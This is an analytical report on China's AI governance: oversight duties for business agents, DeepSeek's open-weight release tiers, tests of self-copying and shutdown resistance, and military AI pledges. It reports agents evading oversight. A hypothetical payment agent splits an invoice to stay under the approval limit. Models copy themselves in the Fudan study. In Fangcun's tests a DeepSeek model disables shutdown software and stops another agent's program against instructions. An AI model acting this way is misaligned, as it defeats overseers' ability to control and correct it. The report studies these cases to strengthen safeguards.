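A furniture maker in Foshan might use an agent in its accounts department. The agent would read suppliers' invoices, match them with orders and pay them through the company's bank. It would also edit supplier records in the production database, the live one that the factory and warehouse use.

| Step | Duty that applies | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The company sets up the agent | Unique identity | The agent works under the finance director's login, and nobody can tell their actions apart |
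| The IT department grants access | Least privilege | The database offers access to every table or to none |
| An invoice arrives | Detect misbehaviour | A hidden instruction looks like ordinary text |
| A payment falls due | Human approval, user's final decision | There are too many requests to read |
| Someone notices an error | Intervene and block | The agent halts halfway through a transaction |
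| Staff repair the damage | Recover | The money has gone, or the backup is out of date |
| The company changes supplier of agents | Revoke credentials, clear processes | A scheduled task goes on paying every month |

The agent's access rights are easy to get wrong. It needs permission to pay suppliers and to update their records. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent change a supplier's bank account number and then send money to the new account. A fraudster would only have to hide an instruction to do this in an invoice. The company should therefore not let the agent edit account numbers, and should have an employee phone the supplier whenever one changes. Under the May policy, this decision belongs to the user alone.

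At first the company asks its accounts manager to approve everything. The agent sends her 600 requests a day, and checking each one properly takes a minute, so she would need ten hours a day. Within a week she is approving requests without checking them properly. The company has a record of human approval for every payment but very little control over the payments.

It then asks for approval only for payments above 10,000 yuan. The agent later settles an invoice for 48,000 yuan in five payments of 9,600. Smaller payments went through faster and the agent's job was to pay bills on time, so it could have split the invoice without intending to deceive anyone. A limit on the daily total per supplier would catch this trick, but probably not other workarounds the agent might find next.

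Whether a payment can be reversed may matter more than its amount. Under Singapore's guidance on agents, organisations should consider the scope of an agent's actions, its autonomy and whether its actions are reversible before deploying it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026). The furniture maker can probably recover 50,000 yuan from a timber merchant it has dealt with for ten years, but it may never recover 2,000 yuan sent to an unknown account abroad. If the accounts manager reviewed only payments to new or changed accounts, she might have eight requests a day and could read them all.

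The company could also make some actions reversible for a while. For example, it could hold every payment for two hours before the bank releases it, and anyone who spotted a mistake in that time could cancel it. Suppliers would get their money slightly later, which most businesses could accept, but a two-hour delay would be unacceptable for an agent that blocks stolen credit cards.

Backups alone are not enough to undo the agent's changes to the company's database, even if the backups are stored where the agent cannot delete them. If the agent corrupted some records on Monday and staff noticed on Thursday, restoring Monday's copy would wipe out three days of genuine orders. To reverse only the agent's edits, staff need a log of individual changes. This works only if the agent had its own identity from the start, which is the first step in the appendix.

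The stop button should normally let the agent finish or cancel the transaction in progress, then prevent it from starting another. If the manager halts the agent after it has paid an invoice but before it has recorded the payment, it may pay the same invoice again when it restarts. In an emergency, such as when the agent is sending money to a fraudster every few seconds, the manager should be able to stop it immediately, even if that leaves payments or records incomplete.

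### Agents that a developer runs for itself

The May policy was written with users like the accounts manager in mind. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong warned about frontier models that escape their sandboxes and attack real systems. In that case there may be no such user, because a model in a test environment has usually not been released, and the only people in a position to stop it work for its developer.

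Two weeks later TC260 described the same problem in more technical terms. Agents have permission to access networks, run programs and handle files. If behavioural limits, sandbox isolation and live monitoring are all inadequate, a model's faulty reasoning can lead directly to real operations. Besides the escapes from test environments, TC260 reports that advanced models have repeatedly carried out simulated multi-step attacks in research and tests.

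Whether China's documents on agents apply in this situation depends on which one a regulator picks up.

| Text | Status | Written for | Does it cover a developer's internal agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions of May 2026 | Policy | Developers, users and public bodies | Partly: safety applies to research, but the rights belong to users |
| GB/Z 185-2026 | Guiding document | Developers whose agents connect with others | Probably only if the agents connect to outside ones |
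| TC260 guidelines of July 2026 | Guidance | Organisations that deploy or use agents | Yes, on a plain reading |
| Draft guide on agent interactions | Consultation closed in August 2026 | Providers of agent services | Probably not |
| Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Everyone from researchers to users | Yes |
| Mandatory standard | In drafting, due around December 2027 | Not yet known | Open |

The rules arguably do apply inside the laboratory. The May policy defines agents by their abilities, without mentioning whether the public can use them, and it extends the bottom line of safety to research and development. The guidelines that TC260 issued on 1 July address organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). That description fits an AI company whose engineers leave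 coding agents running overnight.

The argument is weaker for the final decision, which matters most. The same policy calls agents a form of "products and services", and its safeguards are written for two parties with different interests, a company that supplies the agent and a person who relies on it. A developer running its own agent is both parties, so it informs itself of the agent's decisions and authorises whatever it likes. The rule against exceeding the user's authorisation therefore hardly restrains it. The people an escaped agent would harm, such as the patients of a hospital whose network it breaks into, are not users and have no say under the policy.

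Having a person approve each step would not suit agents under test, because testers often want to find out what a model does when it believes nobody will interfere. Control has to come from the test environment instead. The machine should have no connection to outside networks, any passwords the model finds there should be useless elsewhere, and someone on duty should be able to cut the power if an alarm goes off because the model is trying to get out. A person would still make the important decision of whether to start the run.

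Internal agents are currently covered by guidance, and also by the ethics review if a committee considers them highly autonomous. The mandatory standard could change that, but its title is ambiguous. 智能体应用 can mean the use of agents, which would include a laboratory's own, or agent applications, meaning finished products. The drafters could resolve this by writing the scope clause to cover any agent that can reach the internet or a live system, including one under test.

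Companies would object that such a clause covers every office assistant that can open a web page, including the whole staff's "digital employees" at a firm like Tuya. The drafters could answer by making the duties depend on what each agent is permitted to do. An agent that looks up train times would need little more than an identity and an off switch, while one that can run programs on outside machines would need isolation, live monitoring and a named person who can shut it down at any hour.

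## Red lines set by Chinese developers and what tests of their models found

While officials draft the standard for agents, Chinese developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model is too dangerous to release. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reports that on 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, posted a summary of its "systemic risk" policy in the transparency section of its website. The summary explains how DeepSeek intends to make this decision. DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), so it does not bind other developers.

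The policy matters because DeepSeek had released its models unusually freely. In an earlier explanation of how its models work, DeepSeek said it publicly released "all model weights" under a permissive licence. It still favours open weights, but now attaches conditions. It has not withdrawn any particular model from download, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

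### DeepSeek's conditions for open release

The company looks at four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that the company uses "loss of control" to mean that people might no longer be able to steer a model reliably, modify it or shut it down. This is close to the narrow sense of 失控.

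According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek runs three kinds of evaluation, which measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the protections work. The company distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to from one that does deceive them. It also considers what resources a model can access and where people will use it.

DeepSeek assesses the release of a model's weights separately from access through its website or its API, the connection that other companies' programs use. Permission to offer a model online does not include permission to publish its weights. The company can filter requests and answers on its own servers, but a downloaded model does not include those filters. It therefore runs tests without these filters on every model it might release openly.

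In each risk area, DeepSeek then compares the new model with existing ones and puts it in one of three tiers:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model passes the applicable safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the frontier models that companies offer only through controlled channels. DeepSeek must analyse the risk against its red lines, apply strict protections and obtain approval. It should also consider releasing the model in stages.
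- **L3:** The model equals or beats the frontier models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis ends with an internally documented margin of safety.

A new ethics committee must approve the release of weights at L2 and L3. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek can invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed. China's ethics review measures already call for such committees, so this one may also be meant to meet that requirement.

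### An invented model goes through the policy

In this hypothetical example, DeepSeek has trained a new model and tested it without filters. All the scores below are invented, on a scale where 100 means the most dangerous ability.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Strongest frontier model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 45 | 70 | 74 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological threats | 50 | 65 | 40 | L1 |
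| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 72 | 60 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 60 | 35 | L2 |

The new model scores about 52 on average, against 67 for the frontier models, which would seem to put it well within L2. But comparing the models area by area, as DeepSeek does, shows that the new model is better at attacking computers than any other model on the market.

DeepSeek might still put the model on its website, where the company could refuse suspicious requests, watch for unusual patterns and close accounts. For the weights, someone has to do the red-line analysis, which means estimating the risk that remains after all protections and comparing it with the most risk the company will accept. The gap between the two is the margin of safety.

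To see how hard that is, suppose the company's limit is that amateurs using the model should succeed in no more than 5 per cent of simulated attacks on a hospital network. In 100 attempts they succeed three times. The measured rate is two percentage points below the limit, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. With 30 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would narrow to roughly 2 to 4 per cent, which would be much stronger evidence of a margin. DeepSeek's rule calls for a "sufficient" margin, so a company under pressure to release could accept the first result.

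If the committee finds the risk unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. The last option would be the most attractive commercially. Alibaba and Tencent have both released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, from the Bulgarian news site Actualno. In the hypothetical case, DeepSeek might lower the cyber score from 74 to 60, which would move the model to L2 and exempt it from the hardest test.

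This has two problems. First, security teams would get a worse tool, because the skills that help an attacker find a flaw also help a defender fix it. Second, anyone with the weights can train the model further, which may restore the ability. DeepSeek would need to know how much effort that takes before relying on the lower score, because a reduction that a skilled person could undo in an afternoon should hardly count toward a margin of safety.

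The committee makes the final decision, and its regular members all work for DeepSeek. Some of them will have worked on the model for months, and those from product and operations will know how a delay would hurt the business. They may well decide responsibly, but no outsider has to approve the decision, and the documents that justify an L3 release stay inside the company.

### Tiers that move with the competition

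DeepSeek's tiers depend on how a model ranks against its rivals, so a model's tier can change even if the model doesn't. If another company published an open-weight model with a cyber score of 76, DeepSeek's model at 74 would drop from L3 to L1. It would no longer need a red-line analysis or the committee's approval for that risk, even though its ability to attack hospitals would be the same.

This reasoning has some merit. An attacker who can already download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one, so withholding the weaker model would deprive researchers and businesses of it while protecting almost nobody. It would also be odd to hold DeepSeek responsible for a danger that a competitor's release had already created.

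But a second dangerous model can still make things worse. It might be smaller, cheaper to run or easier to adapt, and more people might know how to use it. The problem is bigger when several companies follow the same rule, because each can point to the others' releases and the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for everyone. DeepSeek could solve this by setting a fixed level of ability in each area above which a model always goes to the committee, whatever other companies have released.

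The ranking can also overstate a model's danger. If every existing model were poor at some dangerous task, the best of them would count as L3 while posing little danger. It would presumably pass the red-line analysis, and the extra time this would take the company seems reasonable.

The policy is less useful to outsiders trying to work out where the red lines are. According to Actualno, DeepSeek says the lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is only beginning. Vague limits are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored companies' safety policies, gave every company less than 25 per cent for how it defined the risk it would tolerate. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. They also did badly on loss of control, where most described research they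 hoped to do instead of protections they had.

DeepSeek also says its framework can evolve. It has to, because the models DeepSeek compares itself with change every few months. But unless the company publishes its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the framework has been improved or weakened.

### Yellow lines as well as red ones

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 that sets two lines for each risk. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a level of danger that the developer should not tolerate. Below the yellow line, the developer can release a model as usual and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, it should strengthen its protections and restrict who can use the model. Past the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

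These lines depend on what a model could do, not on how it compares with others, so a competitor's release would not move a model from red to yellow. The framework also applies earlier in development than DeepSeek's rule on weights, because a developer might have to stop work on a model it never planned to publish.

The disadvantage is that someone has to set the lines before there is much evidence. Analysts following the framework look at where people will use the model, where the threat comes from and which abilities would make harm possible. For AI-assisted biological attacks, experts could easily disagree on all three. DeepSeek avoids some of this disagreement by starting with a comparison it can run.

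DeepSeek apparently consulted version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, among other research, according to *DeepSeek的AI安全红线政策，符合国内的监管要求吗？* (数码风物志, 2026). The article is labelled as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence that a version 2.0 is in use.

Combining rankings with fixed lines would probably work better than using either alone. DeepSeek could use its rankings to decide how closely to examine a model, and fixed yellow and red lines to decide what to do with it. Its red-line analysis is a step in this direction, although the analysis is optional for models at L1.

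### Tests of self-copying

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that AI had already crossed a red line by copying itself. They gave two open-weight models tools for operating a computer and asked each to create a separate, working copy of itself. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 90 per cent of the trials, and Llama 3.1-70B, from the American company Meta, in 50 per cent. The claim attracted attention because both models were smaller and weaker than the leading models of the time.

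The result was less alarming than the claim, because the researchers told the models to copy themselves and gave them an undefended computer to do it on. A model trying to escape would also have to find computers elsewhere, use them without paying or being noticed, and keep running once people started looking for it. Anyone could already download both models, so an extra copy posed little danger in itself.

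Still, the Fudan study showed that a model could copy its own files without serious difficulty. Only three months earlier, TC260 had listed self-copying as a distant possibility. After the study, a sensible safety plan could no longer assume that a model was unable to copy its files, and had to rely on keeping it away from places where it could put them.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory reached a less alarming conclusion in 2025, when it tested models from several developers in seven areas and found that none crossed any of its red lines. For self-copying, most models were in the green zone, and some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were in the yellow zone. The results for deception and scheming were similar.

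Persuasion was a greater concern, with most models already in the yellow zone. The paper could not rule out that most models also belonged there for biological and chemical risks. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for carrying out AI research without supervision.

Within about seven months, one group of Chinese researchers said that models had crossed the red line on self-copying, and another said that none had. The two groups may still agree about the facts. The Fudan group counted making a working copy as crossing the line, while the laboratory evidently required more, as one would expect of a line that is supposed to stop a company's work. To interpret a claim that a model has "crossed a red line", readers first need to know what its author thinks should happen next.

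Both studies are now old. The laboratory tested models from before the shift to agents, so its finding on cyberattacks in particular is very weak evidence about current models. The laboratory also develops its own models, which gives it useful expertise but means it is not fully neutral.

### The shutdown test of October 2026

The most informative recent test is by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. In October 2026, it ran 34 evaluations on an agent powered by DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017. They tested whether the agent would exceed the user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people.

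According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the DeepSeek model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of the tests when warned that it was about to be shut down. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it disabled the software in 2 per cent. In another test, a long task, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere with it.

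Fangcun's researchers think the model's drive to finish a task can override its caution. The large drop supports this, because a model trying to survive would have little reason to change its behavior over one extra sentence, while a model pursuing its task might treat the sentence as part of that task. This explanation fits TC260's more recent account of loss of control better than its early one about a struggle for power.

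A company using such an agent has good reason to include the sentence saying that shutdown is allowed. Even then, the agent fails 2 per cent of the time, and an engineer cannot rely on every user to remember the sentence in every long task.

The exact figures should be read with caution. Fangcun itself cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test. That could make the results look better than normal use, if the model behaved more carefully because of the test, or worse, if it treated the shutdown software as a puzzle that the testers wanted it to solve. The rates also depend heavily on the wording and the setting, so the gap between the 39 per cent and CAICT's lower figure for OpenAI's o3 does not show that DeepSeek's model is several times as dangerous.

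Fangcun was fairly independent of DeepSeek. It took no money or free computing from the company and used the same public API as any customer. It ran the tests from 4 to 25 October, but the new model only came out on the 17th, so the earlier runs were presumably of the older DeepSeek models used for comparison. The new model did better than the older ones in several tests, including those on blackmail and access to dangerous tools.

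In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said the aim was to draw attention to problems common to large models, not to accuse DeepSeek of special failings. His company sells AI safety, so he has a commercial interest in that attention, but his point is fair. Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, said developers cannot rely on training alone and also need outside monitoring while a model is running.

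The test suggests a gap in DeepSeek's new policy. A model like V4.1 Flash could be weaker than the best open-weight model in all four risk areas and so be classed as L1, which requires no committee review. Yet its behaviour when facing shutdown would worry many people more than a high score on a hacking test. Resistance to shutdown is a tendency, and even a fairly weak model can have it. DeepSeek says it tests for tendencies, so its ordinary safety assessment might catch the problem. It would be safer for the committee to review any model, whatever its tier, that disables its shutdown mechanism more than very rarely.

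### How much developers publish

Most Chinese models come with no public evidence of this sort. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, examined 857 models from China's nine leading AI companies. Safety test results had been published for only 3.6 per cent of them, according to Actualno, which would be about 31 models.

The press has reported the 3.6 per cent figure second-hand, and it should be treated with some care, mainly because the average of 95 models per company must include many sizes, updates and specialised versions of the same model. Each variant of a small translation model does not need a full study of biological risks. If each company had released ten important models, and all 31 sets of results were for those, about a third of the important models would have had published tests. Coverage of important models could therefore be better than 3.6 per cent suggests,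 though even a third would be poor.

Developers may also have run tests without publishing the results. According to South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, a person familiar with the matter said in 2025 that DeepSeek had evaluated its models internally for frontier risks. The newspaper added that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce such results.

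In December 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2 with a system card, the document that describes a model, which did not mention any safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* called this extremely irresponsible if the company had really skipped them. Its author thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but argued that developers need to test early to notice when a model becomes dangerous. He also worried that American companies could use DeepSeek's silence to justify cutting corners themselves.

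Under the new policy, outsiders know which tests DeepSeek intends to run but may not see the results, because the company only has to document its margin of safety internally. This is odd for a developer that defends open weights partly because they increase transparency. There may be good reasons to keep some details of a biological test secret, but the company could still publish each model's tier, the size of the margin and the number of attempts it is based on.

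Open weights make it easier for others to fill the gap. Li points out that researchers can examine an open-weight model more closely than a closed one. But they can do so only after release, when it is too late to withhold the model.

### Industry pledges and a national network

DeepSeek had already promised more openness than this in December 2024, when it and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The companies promised, among other things, to run exercises in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour and to be transparent about their frontier models. The document came from an industry alliance whose secretariat is at CAICT, and it closely resembles the commitments that companies from several countries had made in Seoul that May.

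The pledge consists mostly of promises about procedure. A signatory could run the exercises, find that its model helps people make a nerve agent, and publish the weights anyway without clearly breaking any of them. If the SemiAnalysis figure is even roughly right, many signatories have also been slow to keep their promise of transparency. DeepSeek's policy goes further than the pledge because it describes a situation in which the company will not release a model.

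The China AI Safety and Development Association could help turn such promises into common practice. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, and its founders presented it in Paris in February 2025. Internationally, it serves roughly as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and other countries, but it has no power within China to issue rules or halt a release, and its members still do most of the testing.

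The association's influence comes from its members. The same institutions test models, advise the government and talk to foreign experts, so a method that one develops can spread quickly. The association could, for example, persuade developers to run the same shutdown test before release and report the results in the same way. That would be more useful than another pledge because customers and officials could compare models, but it would still depend on developers agreeing to take part.

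### Whether voluntary lines lead to law

The four questions for any stated line show how much these texts leave to developers.

| Question | DeepSeek's policy | Shanghai framework | 2024 commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden? | Publishing weights at L3 without a documented margin of safety | Continuing as usual past a red line | Little that is specific |
| Who is bound? | DeepSeek | Developers that adopt it | 17 signatories |
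| Who checks? | DeepSeek's own committee | The developer, or testers it invites | Mainly the signatories |
| What follows a breach? | Whatever DeepSeek decides | Nothing in law | Possible embarrassment |

By this measure, DeepSeek's rule is more precise than most official statements on human control, but it has weaker enforcement than the modest ban on virtual partners for minors. 刘 doubts that companies will follow their own safety rules when these conflict with business. DeepSeek could face such a conflict during a long pause. Developers choose its models partly because they can run them on their own machines, and a competitor with no such policy could win those developers over.

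The case in favour is that voluntary lines in China often become mandatory. TC260's guidance has repeatedly fed into standards, and regulators often build on procedures that companies already use. DeepSeek has now publicly accepted that a developer should test a model without its filters before publishing the weights, and that some models may fail. Other companies will find it harder to tell a regulator that such testing is impossible. DeepSeek's policy appeared less than three months after Framework 3.0, and Actualno treats it as a direct result of the change in official thinking. That is plausible, although the timing alone does not prove it.

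A voluntary line is not a good model for a law just because it came early. If the CAC copied DeepSeek's tiers as they stand, it would make a moving standard binding, and one careless release would lower the requirements for the whole country. It would also let each developer decide whether its own models comply. The parts worth adopting are the tests without filters, the separate decision on weights and the requirement that the developer show a margin of safety before release.

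A regulator could start by requiring developers to submit these test results before they upload the weights of any model at L2 or above, and to report every model that disabled its shutdown mechanism. This would fill part of the gap in the existing rules on open weights without banning anything. Officials could also learn whether the tests are any good before making a company's right to publish depend on them. Until someone outside the company has that information, DeepSeek's red line depends only on the seven or more colleagues who have to uphold it.

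## Military AI, nuclear weapons and the understandings with the United States

China's red lines on AI in weapons come from its diplomats, its defence ministry and Xi's meetings with American presidents. China has no published law on which military decisions a machine may make. The Cybersecurity Law leaves the security of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Neither the CAC nor DeepSeek's committee decides how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses AI.

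### The decision to use nuclear weapons

China's clearest and narrowest red line on AI concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by War on the Rocks (2026), an American publication on defence and strategy. Both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily disown it.

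The pledge plainly rules out a computer that detects an attack and launches missiles in response without human approval. Standing orders are a harder case. A leader could decide in peacetime that a computer should launch if it loses contact with the capital, and the computer could act on that order months later without anyone deciding at that point to use nuclear weapons. The two presidents did not say whether this would count as human control. It probably should not, since the pledge covers the decision to use the weapons and a standing order leaves that decision to a machine.

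The pledge does not cover warning and targeting systems. A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the two countries, and detecting it and briefing the leadership use up much of that time. If warning software wrongly detects forty missiles, a president with ten minutes left may order retaliation for an attack that never happened. This would not violate the pledge, because the president made the decision.

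In 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. An AI system that combined satellite images, radar and intercepted messages might make fewer mistakes than the Soviet satellites, but an officer would find it harder to see why a particular report could be wrong.

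War on the Rocks describes other ways AI could distort a decision that formally stays with people. Intelligence software may invent facts, and in simulated crises some language models, including DeepSeek's, were more likely to recommend nuclear options. The article also mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the two countries in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

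How much this matters for China depends on when it would retaliate. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it planned to absorb an attack before answering it. Under that plan, its leaders would usually recognize a false alarm because no missiles would land. The Pentagon says in its annual reports on the Chinese military that China is now building the ability to launch while an attack is still on its way, which would make its leaders rely far more on the warning system.

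Two months before Lima, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a broader line at a summit on military AI in Seoul, but China did not. The summit document called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and "informing" would include early warning. China may have objected to other parts of the text or to the forum, so this doesn't prove that it wants to avoid limits on AI in warning systems, but it makes the narrow wording in Lima less likely to have been an oversight. Chinese officials also knew of the wider danger, having warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

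### Weapons that China calls unacceptable

For conventional weapons, the most detailed Chinese text is a working paper of July 2022. China submitted it to the government experts who discuss lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It divides such weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The paper lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable system:

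- It carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
- It works without human intervention or control during its whole task.
- Nobody can end its mission once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, setting or target.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China introduced the list with the words "include but not limited to" and did not say explicitly whether a weapon must have all five features. One feature can hardly be enough, because every artillery shell is lethal and cannot be recalled once fired, so a one-feature test would rule out artillery. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five, and outside analysts have generally read the list that way.

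Under a possible intermediate reading, a weapon is prohibited if it is lethal and fully autonomous and has at least one of the other three features. A weapon can have or lack each of the five features, which gives 32 combinations. The strict reading prohibits one of these, and this intermediate reading prohibits seven.

For example, an army could release 200 small armed drones over a battlefield with orders to destroy military vehicles for six hours. The drones would choose every target themselves, and no person would look at a target before a drone hit it.

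| Version of the swarm | If all five features are required | If lethality, autonomy and one more are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can recall it, it tells tanks from buses, and its software is fixed | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| The same, but nobody can recall it | Not prohibited | Prohibited |
| Nobody can recall it, and it learns in ways its makers did not expect | Not prohibited | Prohibited |
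| The same, and it attacks anything that moves | Prohibited | Prohibited |

If the drones identify vehicles correctly 95 per cent of the time, about ten of every 200 attacks would hit the wrong vehicle, and some of those vehicles might be ambulances. A lawyer could still argue that a weapon with this error rate does not kill "regardless" of its target. The strict reading would therefore allow an army to use drones that nobody can recall and that change their own behaviour in flight, provided they can usually distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

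The strict reading would ban only a small part of what is already unlawful. The one version it prohibits was already covered by the laws of war, which forbid attacks that make no distinction between soldiers and civilians.

The paper sets much more demanding conditions for "acceptable" weapons. They may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the laws of war. Of the four swarms, only the one with a working recall could meet these conditions. The second and third would be neither acceptable nor, on the strict reading, unacceptable, and China did not say how such weapons should be treated. A government that wanted to build them and its critics could therefore cite different parts of the paper in their support.

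The paper is a non-binding contribution to negotiations, and China has not publicly adopted the list as a rule for the PLA.

### The defence ministry's call for human primacy

On 11 March 2026 the defence ministry took a stricter position, at least in words. Its spokesman, Jiang Bin, called for human primacy in military uses of AI and human control of "all relevant weapon systems", according to China Daily's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). He opposed letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" and giving algorithms "the power to determine life and death", and warned that doing so risked "technological runaway". MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026) describes this danger as loss of technological control.

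Drones that choose their own targets have the power that Jiang wanted to keep from algorithms, so all four swarms would be unacceptable under his statement, including the one that operators can recall. His remark about war decisions also covers software that only advises commanders, which the nuclear pledge does not cover. But he did not say how much influence on those decisions would be too much.

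Jiang was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI and had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. He criticised American conduct and named no Chinese weapon or limit on the PLA. One of his complaints, about using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, has little to do with human control, because an invasion violates sovereignty even if people make every decision in it.

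Chinese military planning works against human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the PLA wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its adversaries. He worries that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone first defines which decisions people must make. Like the accounts manager with 600 payments a day, an officer who has four seconds to approve each strike has little time to check it, and a strike cannot be reversed.

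Chinese diplomats at the UN have been more general. In November 2026 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI and unmanned systems could help keep the peace but could also escalate conflicts, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing technology, and he warned against stretching the idea of national security or putting up technological barriers, presumably with American export controls in mind. Elbalad's report mentions no limit on any weapon.

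### What each government reported from Washington and Shenzhen

Xi and President Trump discussed AI in Washington in late September 2026 and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The accounts of the two meetings differ subtly.

| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | AI must stay under human control; a dialogue on AI; a channel for incidents | A dialogue on "super intelligence"; a channel for incidents |
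| Shenzhen, November | The two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, on television: people must always take part in military decisions |

In September the two sides largely agreed on the practical results. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) listed the incident channel and the dialogue, with its next round in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House fact sheet contained the same two items.

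China added the general wording on human control. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI's development under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese readout repeated the idea. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that this was China's position too.

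The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI. China's foreign ministry gave a noncommittal reply, saying that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese texts have continued to use "artificial intelligence".

The broadest claim concerns the November meeting, and it is also the least well documented. On 20 November Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the interview. In the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and he later said that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved.

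These are different rules. If people must take part in any military decision, someone has to look at every strike. If they must take part only in launching a major operation, a general could approve an offensive and leave drones to choose the targets for the rest of the day. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the question of whether approving the whole operation would be enough or whether a commander must confirm each attack. Bessent did not say. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who only receives a report of the machine's choices is in some sense involved.

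The Trump administration uses "SI" for AI in general, so Bessent almost certainly meant to include present systems. But the term could also cause trouble, because taken literally it might cover only machines far more intelligent than people, which would exempt every weapon now in service.

According to VOA, the understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. In the Chinese account, as quoted by Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control", without referring to the military.

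Bessent was in a good position to know what the presidents said, because he leads the American side of the AI dialogue and had just returned from the trip. He also had a reason to make it sound firm, since he listed it among the trip's major achievements and officials had said beforehand that no tariff cuts would be ready to announce. His account fits what Jiang had said in March, so Xi may well have voiced agreement with something of the kind, but the two governments are much less likely to have settled a text. Unless China publishes these words as its own, the nuclear pledge of 2024 remains the only specific limit on military AI that both governments have put in writing.

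### The incident channel and the November dialogue

The dialogue is civilian. Its first session took place in September during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handles economic policy, and Bessent led it. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* calls the November talks the first, but both governments had already spoken in September of a "next" exchange.

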